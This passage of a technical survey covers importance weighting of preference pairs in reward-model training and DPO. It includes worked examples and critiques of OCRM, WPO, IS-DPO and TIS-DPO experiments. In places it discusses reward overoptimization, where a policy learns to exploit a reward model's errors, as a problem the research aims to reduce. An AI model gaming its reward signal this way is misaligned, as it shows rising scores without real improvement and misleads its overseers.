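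Their correction is per-token, so it leaves the prefix uncorrected. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the remaining bias of such methods into parts from the text before the token, the token itself and the text after it. When the mismatch is small, each part grows in proportion to it, so the error from the uncorrected prefix isn't negligible compared with the error the method fixes. In the experiments of *Beyond Precision* (2026), capping or discarding extreme ratios sometimes only delayed training collapse, and the paper recommends changing the learning-rate schedule instead.

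Preference data are a harder case than any of these because the responses may come from a much older model or an unrelated one, while the policies in reinforcement learning are usually a few updates apart or differ only in rounding. Reward model training also can't use per-token ratios. They work for the policy gradient because it is a sum over tokens, so each term can have its own weight. A reward model's loss has one term for each pair, which needs one weight for both complete responses.

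## Reweighting the data on which a reward model is trained

Multiplying each pair's loss by its pair weight makes a preference dataset resemble comparisons between the target policy's own responses. This changes what a reward model learns only if the model cannot match the true preferences exactly. Suppose a reward model gives $y$ the probability $g_\phi$ of beating $y'$, while the true probability is $g^*$. Its expected loss on that pair exceeds the lowest possible loss by

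$$g^*\log\frac{g^*}{g_\phi}+(1-g^*)\log\frac{1-g^*}{1-g_\phi}\;\ge\;0,$$

which is zero only when $g_\phi=g^*$. If some setting of the parameters makes $g_\phi=g^*$ for every pair, that setting minimizes the average loss whichever pairs are common and whichever are rare. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives this argument for models of any outcome given any input and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira's 2000 paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In preference data, the pairs are the inputs and the labels are the outcomes.

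Weighting therefore adds variance without any benefit when the reward model is correctly specified and the dataset is large. A misspecified model is wrong about some pairs whatever its parameters. Fitting it reduces errors on common pairs by allowing larger errors on rare ones, so the weights affect which pairs have the larger errors.

### Refitting the running example

The cyclic preferences in the running example rule out an exact Bradley–Terry fit. When both responses in a pair are drawn independently from $\mu$, 30% of pairs compare A with B, 20% compare A with C and 12% compare B with C. The other 38% compare a response with itself and provide no training signal. Under $\pi$, the shares for AB and BC swap, so the pair weights are 0.4 for AB, 1 for AC and 2.5 for BC.

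| Comparison | True probability | Pair weight | Fit to pairs from $\mu$ | Fit to reweighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| B beats C | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| C beats A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With C's reward fixed at 0, the unweighted fit gives A a reward of −0.37 and B a reward of −0.61. The weighted fit leaves A at −0.37 and raises B to 0.24, which changes the ranking from C, A, B to B, C, A. Each fit gets one comparison backwards, the one that is rarest in its data.

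Setting the derivative of the loss to zero explains the two rankings. At the best fit, every response $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y'\mid x)\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y'\mid x)\,g^*(x,y,y').$$

The right side is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$, and the left side rises with $y$'s reward. The fitted rewards therefore rank the responses by their win rates against $\mu$, the policy that supplied the data. Against $\mu$, C wins most often and B least. Reweighting replaces $\mu$ with $\pi$, and against $\pi$, B wins most often and A least.

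On pairs of different responses from $\pi$, the unweighted model has an average log loss of 0.737, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same reward. The reweighted model achieves 0.676 by relying heavily on the comparisons of B with C, which are 12% of the data but carry almost half of the weight on pairs of different responses.

Refitting may also have to continue indefinitely. If training followed the new ranking until $\pi$ produced B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, another refit would rank A first, because A usually beats B.

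### Networks that fit every label

In the example, the same pair appears many times with conflicting labels, so no model can agree with all of them. A text dataset seldom repeats a pair, and a large network can learn to reproduce every label, including the mistaken ones. Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) that when this happens, the weights lose most of their influence.

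In their main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, using 5,000 of each. They multiplied the loss on one class by a constant, with weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the network put more images in the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of test images it classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. Weighting still had little effect when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could fit the flipped labels too.

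The explanation lies in the shape of the loss. For a correctly classified example with a large margin $m$ (for a preference pair, the difference between the two rewards), the loss is about $e^{-m}$. A weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)},$$

so weighting the example has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\log w$. Even a weight of 256 takes off only 5.5. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging all the margins, and a fixed reduction matters less and less.

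Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a version of this for linear models trained by gradient descent. If a line or plane can separate the two classes, the model approaches the separator with the widest margin, which does not depend on the weights. Their bound on the remaining distance after $t$ steps is proportional to

$$\frac{\log n+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t},$$

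where $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the widest possible margin, $M$ limits the size of the weights, and $p^*$ describes how much each example contributes to the widest-margin separator. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change the speed of training but not its end point. The logarithm in the denominator makes the approach very slow. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound, so weights may still matter at any training length a developer would use. On examples that no separator can classify correctly, Xu, Ye and Ruan show that the weights continue to determine the solution.

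Byrd and Lipton could preserve some of the weights' effect by stopping early or by penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization), which keeps the margins from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. With a penalty on parameters, however, the strength of the correction depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the weights, and the theory of importance weighting doesn't specify how large the penalty should be. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes some later research that learns the weights during training to make a network more robust, instead of calculating them from a known shift.

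Byrd and Lipton found that removing some examples of one class, unlike weighting them, shifted the trained network's predictions toward the other class. For preference data, a developer could similarly keep each pair with probability $w/W$, where $w$ is the pair's weight and $W$ is the largest weight. The pairs kept would have the target distribution, but on average only one pair in $W$ would remain.

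Reward model training usually ends long before importance weights lose their effect. A language model that Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle under the most extreme weights, while developers normally train that model for three or four. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trains its reward models on each pair only once. Weights of a useful size should still have an effect after one pass.

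### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues developed the most complete use of pair weights for reward models, which they call Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). It addresses *overoptimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during reinforcement learning while the quality people see stops improving or falls. They treat this as covariate shift with an incorrect model. The best reward model for pairs from $\mu$ is generally not the best one for pairs from the current $\pi$, and collecting more data from $\mu$ does not change this. OCRM estimates $\mathcal L_\pi(\phi)$, the ordinary reward-model loss on pairs from $\pi$, by multiplying the loss on each original pair by its pair weight, so it needs no new responses or labels.

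Their theorem bounds the error from having finitely many pairs. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the weighted fit to $n$ pairs and $\phi^*$ the best parameters for $\pi$. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no pair's loss exceeds $\ell_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal L_\pi(\tilde\phi)-\mathcal L_\pi(\phi^*)\le 4W\,\mathfrak R_n+W\,\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac2\delta}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the class of reward models can fit random labels, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. An unweighted reward model satisfies the same bound with $W=1$, but for pairs from $\mu$.

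A large $W$ makes the bound vacuous. Ackermann and colleagues trained on 278,496 pairs in their summarization experiments. With that many pairs and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone exceeds $\ell_{\max}$ once $W$ passes about 194. Exact pair weights can easily be larger than that. With log-normal weights and a KL divergence of 5 nats, half of the total weight belongs to pairs with weights above 22,000.

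The policy changes at every update, so a full correction would retrain the reward model every time. OCRM does it in stages instead:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs, weighted for the current policy. In the first stage every weight is 1.
2. Run PPO against this reward model for a fixed number of responses, with a KL penalty that measures distance from the policy at the start of the stage.
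3. Reset the optimizer and PPO's value network, which predicts how much reward to expect, and begin the next stage.

The usual penalty always measures distance from the original supervised model. Ackermann and colleagues change this reference model because they expect reweighting to shift the region where the reward model is accurate. They found that training worked best in long stages, with the policy trained to convergence against each reward model.

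They first tried the method on a toy problem whose actions are points in a square and whose reward has many peaks. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent all the peaks. It was accurate at first where the initial policy sampled its actions, but it became inaccurate as the policy moved away, and ordinary PPO stopped improving. Retraining with exact weights after every 200,000 samples restored the accuracy near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The result matches the theory, and this is their only experiment with unflattened weights.

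### Results with a simulated labeler

For the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replaced human judges with a *gold model*, a large reward model (8 billion parameters) whose scores are treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses from the supervised model, trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and then used the gold model to evaluate the trained policy. Because the gold model's scores are always available, this set-up allows repeated and consistent evaluations at low cost.

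It also determines what kind of error the weights have to correct. The gold model gives every response one score, and the response with the higher score is always preferred, so the preferences contain no cycles or noise. A reward model can be wrong here because it is too small or was trained on too few pairs, but not for the reason it fails in the running example.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's response to the dataset's reference response. The chat task uses short instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset.

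| Task and model | Supervised model | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
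| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The Pythia 6.9B runs used GRPO instead of PPO. The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two stages and 1.7 for three. Every other row comes from a single seed. The gains on summaries are much larger than that variation, while those on the chat task are only three or four points.

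PPO and three-stage OCRM both trained on 300,000 generated responses, and two-stage OCRM on 200,000, so longer training doesn't explain OCRM's gains on summaries. The extra computation was modest. For Pythia 1B, three-stage OCRM took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for PPO. In one run, a fourth stage raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it to 74.9%.

A method could also score well by exploiting quirks of the gold model, so Ackermann and colleagues repeated the Pythia 1B summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, as both labeler and judge. GPT-4.1 nano slightly favored whichever summary came first, so they showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties. The win rates were 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% for two stages and 70.4% for three, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular judge. However,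 both judges are models, and in each experiment the judge also supplied the labels.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

OCRM produced gains in these experiments, but the weights it used on language models were almost all close to 1. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues divided the new policy's probability by a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probabilities, which limits the ratio to 10, and then raised the ratio to the power 0.001. No weight can therefore exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002, and a pair that is $e^{50}$ times less likely under the new policy than under the old one still has a weight of about 0.95.

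Without the mixture, a pair whose log-ratio is 50 nats gets a weight of $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05, instead of the exact weight of $5\times10^{21}$. With log-normal weights, the divergence shrinks with the square of the exponent, so even if the current policy were 50 nats from $\mu$, the reweighted responses would be only 0.00005 nats from $\mu$.

Ackermann and colleagues liken the exponent of 0.001 to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, since responses in their chat data have 106 tokens. But an exponent of 0.001 corresponds to averaging over 1,000 tokens, and a pair of such responses has only 212. A geometric mean over all 212 would need an exponent of about 0.005, which would give the same 50-nat pair a weight of 1.27.

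OCRM also makes other changes to PPO, and they tested two of those separately. These runs used one seed of Pythia 1B on summaries.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimizer and value network | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL anchor | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for two-stage OCRM. The 1.1-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment, although some of that variation comes from the supervised models, which also differed between seeds. The moved-anchor run scored 4.2 points lower than three-stage OCRM. The extra stage could account for that gap if the moved-anchor run had only two stages, but Ackermann and colleagues do not give its length.

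Changing the exponent also tests whether the correction is responsible for the gains. If it were, a stronger correction should help until the variance became too high. These win rates are for two-stage OCRM without the mixture, again with one seed.

| Exponent | Weight of a pair with a log-ratio of 50 nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.16 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 74.3% |
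| 0.03 | 4.48 | 72.2% |

The win rate falls, recovers and falls again, which looks more like chance than an effect of the exponent. PPO scored 64.4% in these runs, so every exponent improved on it by a similar amount. Chance variation also appears between sets of runs. With the exponent and mixture used in the main experiments, two-stage OCRM reached 74.4% here but only 68.6% in the ablation, where PPO also scored lower.

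Two further results are easier to explain if the weights have little effect. Retraining the reward model every 100,000 responses gave better final results than retraining it every 50,000 or 25,000, even though more frequent retraining should track the policy more closely. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that each reset leaves the value network temporarily inaccurate, which could hide a benefit from more frequent correction. They also found that OCRM kept its advantage over PPO with smaller preference datasets. Weights near 1 could help explain this because they reduce precision very little, whereas strong weights would lose precision quickly as the data shrank.

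Why moving the anchor helps is a separate question. With reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy after one stage is proportional to $\mu\exp(r/\beta)$. Using that policy as the next anchor, with the same reward, gives

$$\mu\exp(r/\beta)\cdot\exp(r/\beta)=\mu\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/2}\right).$$

Two fully converged stages are equivalent in theory to one stage with half the penalty. Weakening the penalty improved PPO in practice, but PPO still performed worse than OCRM.

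Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues took up this puzzle in a 2026 paper on the moved anchor, by then known as *reference resets*, which they identified with the ablation in the OCRM paper. They used the same gold model and summarization task as that paper, but trained with GRPO and tuned the penalty for each method. Reference resets raised Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1% with one reward model and no reweighting. OCRM had reached 74.9% after five stages, but the comparison is loose because the optimizer differed, the penalty was tuned, and resets require many more updates. For Pythia 2.8B, resets reached 76.4%, close to OCRM's 75.4%.

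Qwen 2.5 1.5B is the exception. Resets left it almost unchanged, at 82.0% against 82.5% for ordinary GRPO, while OCRM had raised the same model from 80.5% to 89.6%. Moving the anchor therefore may not account for all of OCRM's gains. The rest could come from the weights, from PPO responding differently to a new anchor, or from the retraining itself. Even without importance weights, a reward model retrained on the same pairs will probably make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors would lose some of that advantage.

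Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues propose that resets work by moving the policy toward responses that the reward model scores accurately, whereas OCRM makes the reward model more accurate on the responses the policy already produces. They sampled responses throughout training, labeled them with the gold model and measured the reward model's loss on them. After each reset, the gradient of the policy's objective grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward model's loss also fell, although the reward model's parameters never changed. They theorize that a policy whose score drops sharply after a small change to its parameters has probably found an error in the reward model, because true quality should vary smoothly between similar responses. Their proof covers continuous actions with Gaussian noise, not text.

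They also replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge, Qwen 2.5 3B reached a 59.2% win rate with this method, compared with 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty and 49.2% with resets. These comparisons did not include OCRM.

Two experiments would show how much the weights contribute to OCRM. One is to run the same stages, with the same retraining, resets and moving anchor, but with every weight equal to 1. The closest ablations keep the first reward model throughout, and the lowest exponent in the sweep is 0.001, not zero. The other experiment is to train one reward model with weights and one without, then compare their accuracy on new pairs from the current policy, which a gold model can easily label. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama report this accuracy for the toy problem, where the weights were exact, but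 for language models they report only the quality of the final policies.

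## Reweighting pairs in direct preference optimization

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs while the policy moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the mismatch between old and new responses arises here too. DPO is therefore *off-policy*, meaning it learns from responses that the current model did not generate and might rarely generate.

PPO samples from the policy during training, so the reward model and the KL penalty both apply to the text the policy is drifting toward. DPO trains without such samples, and its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair. The policy can therefore make both responses a hundred times less likely without changing the loss. The lost probability goes to other text, which nobody has compared.

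DPO also suffers from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it consistently in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained with DPO and two related losses. Performance commonly rises and then falls as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grows, a pattern that *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as a humped curve.

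### How the pairs determine DPO's optimum

As with a reward model, how often each pair appears doesn't affect DPO's optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the policy is flexible enough. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the optimum without assuming that people's preferences follow the model. They assume instead that the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. DPO then converges to

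$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\mu^+(y\mid x)}{\mu^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the dataset labels $y$ as preferred with frequency $\mu^+(y)\mu^-(y')$ and $y'$ as preferred with frequency $\mu^+(y')\mu^-(y)$. The loss is lowest when the difference between their implicit rewards equals the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies, so each implicit reward is $\log(\mu^+/\mu^-)$ plus a constant. Independence therefore makes the recorded labels fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, even if people's true preferences don't.

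Ordinary preference data violate the assumption, because a labeler sees both responses before choosing one, but the formula can still be close to the exact fit. In the running example, $\mu^+$ is 0.500, 0.264 and 0.236 for A, B and C, and $\mu^-$ is 0.500, 0.336 and 0.164. With C's implicit reward fixed at 0, the formula gives −0.36 for A and −0.61 for B, while the exact fit gives −0.37 and −0.61.

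When $\beta$ is small, these modest differences produce a policy that strongly favors one response. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\mu$, DPO on the original pairs converges to a policy that generates C 94% of the time. If the analyst first reweights the pairs to resemble comparisons between responses from $\pi$, the optimal policy generates B 94% of the time.

Reweighting has this effect only because the two responses in a pair are not independent. If they were independent, the pair weight $w(y^+)w(y^-)$ would multiply $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ by the same function of the response, which would cancel in the ratio. The pairs in *Olmo 3* are close to independent, because one model wrote every preferred response and another wrote every rejected one. With unlimited data and a flexible policy, weighting such pairs would not change DPO's optimum.

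Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO does not change the probability of a high-reward response that never appears in the pairs. A neural network uses the same parameters for every response, so training will usually change that probability anyway, but no label determines whether it rises or falls.

In their experiments, the quality of the preferred response mattered more than that of the rejected one. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a larger reward model to rank five responses to each prompt by quality. They tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates here and below, unless noted otherwise, are corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers. When the worst response was always the rejected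 one, improving the preferred response from second worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when the best response was always preferred and the rejected one changed.

Pan and colleagues also study DPO on pairs in which the preferred response is fixed and the rejected one comes from the current policy. For small $\beta$, DPO's gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses with a KL penalty. The two methods performed similarly on the UltraFeedback prompts, at 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning. Moving only the rejected responses toward the current policy therefore does not reproduce DPO on fresh comparisons.

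### Weighting by the policy's own probability

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, begin with an imaginary procedure. Sample two responses from the current policy and look them up in the preference dataset. Keep the pair if the dataset has a label for it and discard it otherwise. Repeating this indefinitely would produce each labeled pair at a rate proportional to $\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)$. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) skips the sampling and puts these probabilities into the loss:

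$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb E_D\left[v(x,y^+)\,v(x,y^-)\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In the derivation, $v(x,y)$ is $\pi(y\mid x)$, which Zhou and colleagues detach from the gradient. Because these probabilities are tiny and vary widely, the method instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A response whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.7 gets a weight of 0.7, and one whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.5 gets 0.5, although the first is about $4\times10^{14}$ times as likely if both have 100 tokens.

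Zhou and colleagues wanted responses from the current policy to have weights near 1, but found that the weights varied widely because the model is more certain about some prompts than others. They tried two adjustments, which they call alignment. Greedy alignment divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at that position. Sampled alignment, the default, divides by the average probability of a token drawn from the policy:

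$$v(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{k}\pi(k\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over the vocabulary. Both divisors come from the current policy and contain nothing about the model that wrote the response.

Ackermann and colleagues object that, because of this omission, WPO corrects the shift only if the original policy was uniform. The imaginary lookup doesn't account for how pairs got into the dataset. Responses that $\mu$ favors are more likely to be there, so the weighted pairs occur at a rate proportional to $\mu(y^+\mid x)\mu(y^-\mid x)\pi(y^+\mid x)\pi(y^-\mid x)$. Removing the first two factors requires the missing denominator. If $\mu$ is uniform, the denominator is the same for every pair, so leaving it out only rescales all the weights by a constant.

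The running example shows how large the error is. The table treats each response as one token, so length normalization has no effect, and it leaves out comparisons of a response with itself.

| Pair | Share of original pairs | WPO weight | Correct pair weight | Share after WPO | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 48% | 0.06 | 0.4 | 32% | 19% |
| A and C | 32% | 0.10 | 1 | 36% | 32% |
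| B and C | 19% | 0.15 | 2.5 | 32% | 48% |

WPO's weights make only about half of the needed correction. A and C become equally common, as they did with GEPO's shared denominator. A reward fitted to the reweighted pairs ranks the responses C, B, A, whereas the original data give C, A, B and the correct weights give B, C, A. Sampled alignment divides every response's weight by 0.38 here, so each response's share of the data stays the same.

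The case for WPO is empirical. Zhou and colleagues trained two models on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with responses generated by other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but each comparison used the same base model and data. Over five seeds, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was 20.6% with DPO and 24.4% with WPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate was 28.2% with DPO and 33.8% with WPO. On Mistral, WPO reached 22.0% without weight alignment and 23.0% with greedy alignment.

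The weights also improved results with other preference losses. The Mistral model's win rate rose from 25.0% to 29.4% with IPO, which uses a squared loss, and from 21.5% to 21.9% with SimPO, which needs no reference model. With KTO, which learns from single responses instead of pairs, it rose from 14.9% to 21.1%. The unweighted SimPO and KTO scores come from publicly released models, so differences in training may explain part of the gains with those two losses.

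In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues got less favorable results when they compared WPO with DPO in the six settings where they tested OCRM. WPO won in three, by 3.3, 1.2 and 1.0 percentage points, and lost in the other three, by 3.1, 1.5 and 0.3. Only the 3.3-point gain, for Pythia 1B on summaries, is an average over several seeds. Their pairs came from the supervised model that training started from, so WPO had less mismatch to correct than with UltraFeedback. Its gains there may come partly from giving less weight to text that is unlikely under the model, which requires no knowledge of $\mu$.

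Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the preferred response alone did worse than DPO in most settings. They conclude that resembling the policy's own output matters more for rejected responses than for preferred ones.

However, a one-sided weight changes the apparent preferences as well as the frequency of each pair. In the running example, people prefer B to C 70% of the time. Weighting by the policy's probability for the rejected response multiplies B's wins by 0.5 and C's wins by 0.3, which raises B's apparent win rate to 80%. Weighting by its probability for the preferred response instead lowers the rate to 58%. The first version therefore favors responses that the policy rarely writes, and the second favors those it writes often. This could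 explain some of the difference, although length normalization weakens the effect.

### A capped ratio to the reference policy

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, include a denominator. They start from a problem with DPO's built-in regularization. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Near the start of training, when $\rho$ is small,

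$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\approx\log2-\frac{\beta}{2}\rho+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2.$$

The middle term makes the preferred response relatively more likely, and the squared term limits the change. If both responses are independent draws from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so DPO on fresh pairs includes an approximate KL penalty. On old pairs, the squared term only keeps the log-ratios of recorded responses close to one another, which doesn't stop probability from moving to responses outside the data.

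Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},\,M\right).$$

The formula is printed with "max" in the paper, which would set a minimum weight, but the abstract describes a maximum. Without the cap, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh pairs if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ generated the data. In the theorem that recovers the KL gradient, the weight stays outside the derivative, as it would if it were detached.

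Nguyen and colleagues check the theorem on a problem with four actions. With a large $\beta$, the gradient of the ordinary squared term points in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient. With a small $\beta$, the policy moves further from the reference, and the two gradients can point in opposing directions. The gradient of the weighted term stays close to the KL gradient for $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

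The next experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to summarize Reddit posts, using a gold reward model both to label preferences and to judge the results. With weak regularization ($\beta=0.01$), DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30–40% of the data and got worse as their KL divergence grew. IS-DPO stayed much closer to the reference policy and did not decline. With $\beta=0.1$, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate, so the weights don't simply act as a stronger penalty.

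Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, because training effectively halts at a square-root KL divergence of about 5.5, or 30 nats. Exact importance weighting is impractical at this distance. If the weights are log-normal, half of the recorded pairs have a weight below $e^{-60}$, and only about one in 50 million has a weight above 1. Nguyen and colleagues report that the average ratio falls during training, so fewer pairs affect the policy. They consider this useful because the policy stops learning from data that no longer resemble its output. However, correct weights average 1, so once the average is close to zero, the weighted loss no longer estimates the loss on fresh pairs, and its main effect is to stop training.

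The best cap tested was $e^1$, or about 2.7, with a win rate of about 92% on summaries. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, GPT-4 judged IS-DPO better than the dataset's preferred response 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO, with standard deviations over three seeds of 0.9 and 0.6 points, respectively. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO scored 6.33% and DPO scored 5.81%, a difference of about four of the 805 instructions. The AlpacaEval models were trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from many other models, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ was not the correct denominator there.

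Image generators show a similar pattern. *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. Its weight compares the model's probability for one of these steps with either the reference model's probability or one derived from the training image, and is limited to a narrow range around 1. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, weights fell below 0.9 only in about the 60 least noisy of 1,000 steps, and leaving such steps out made training more stable.

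They also trained this model on preferences between images that it could hardly reproduce, made by much stronger generators including Flux and DALL·E 3. Ordinary DPO for diffusion models reduced its accuracy on a preference benchmark. Adding importance weights prevented this drop but brought no clear improvement. Neither version of the weight uses the probability of an image under the generator that made it, so the weights could not have corrected for the mismatch between those generators and the model. Yang and colleagues report that the full method outperformed DPO for images and video when the data were less mismatched.

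### Token weights for an idealized dataset

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) also use the term "importance sampling", but their target is an ideal dataset rather than the current policy. They note that DPO treats all the tokens in a response alike, even though a preferred response can contain bad tokens and a rejected one good tokens. In their ideal dataset, the next token would have the same expected reward at every position. They justify this with an upper bound on the chance that a preferred response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. The bound gets looser as token rewards vary more, but that does not prove that such errors become more common.

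Suppose that, after some opening words, the recorded data continue with a good token 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, with rewards of 1 and −1. The expected reward is 0.6. In the ideal dataset, each token would appear half the time, making the expected reward zero. The importance weights are therefore $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for the good token and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for the bad one. These weights don't depend on the current policy, so they would stay the same even if it stopped generating the bad token.

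These weights first enter a reinforcement learning objective. Solving that objective for the reward, as DPO does, inverts them. The good token gets a factor of 1.6 and the bad one 0.4. With $c_t$ for the inverted weight, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb E_D\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_t c_t^+\log\frac{\pi(y_t^+\mid x,y_{<t}^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^+\mid x,y_{<t}^+)}-\beta\sum_t c_t^-\log\frac{\pi(y_t^-\mid x,y_{<t}^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^-\mid x,y_{<t}^-)}-\eta\right)\right],$$

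where $\eta$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' weighted sums of token-level KL divergences. The factors are inside the logistic function, so they change how much each token contributes to the implicit reward. WPO and IS-DPO instead change how much each pair contributes to the total loss.

The true token rewards are unknown, so Liu and colleagues estimate them with two extra models, one that favors good responses and one that favors bad ones. The estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the token, clipped to between −0.5 and 1.5. The factor is the exponential of this estimate for preferred responses and of its negative for rejected ones, so it can range from 0.61 to 4.48 in a preferred response and from 0.22 to 1.65 in a rejected one. They compute the factors in advance, and no gradient passes through them.

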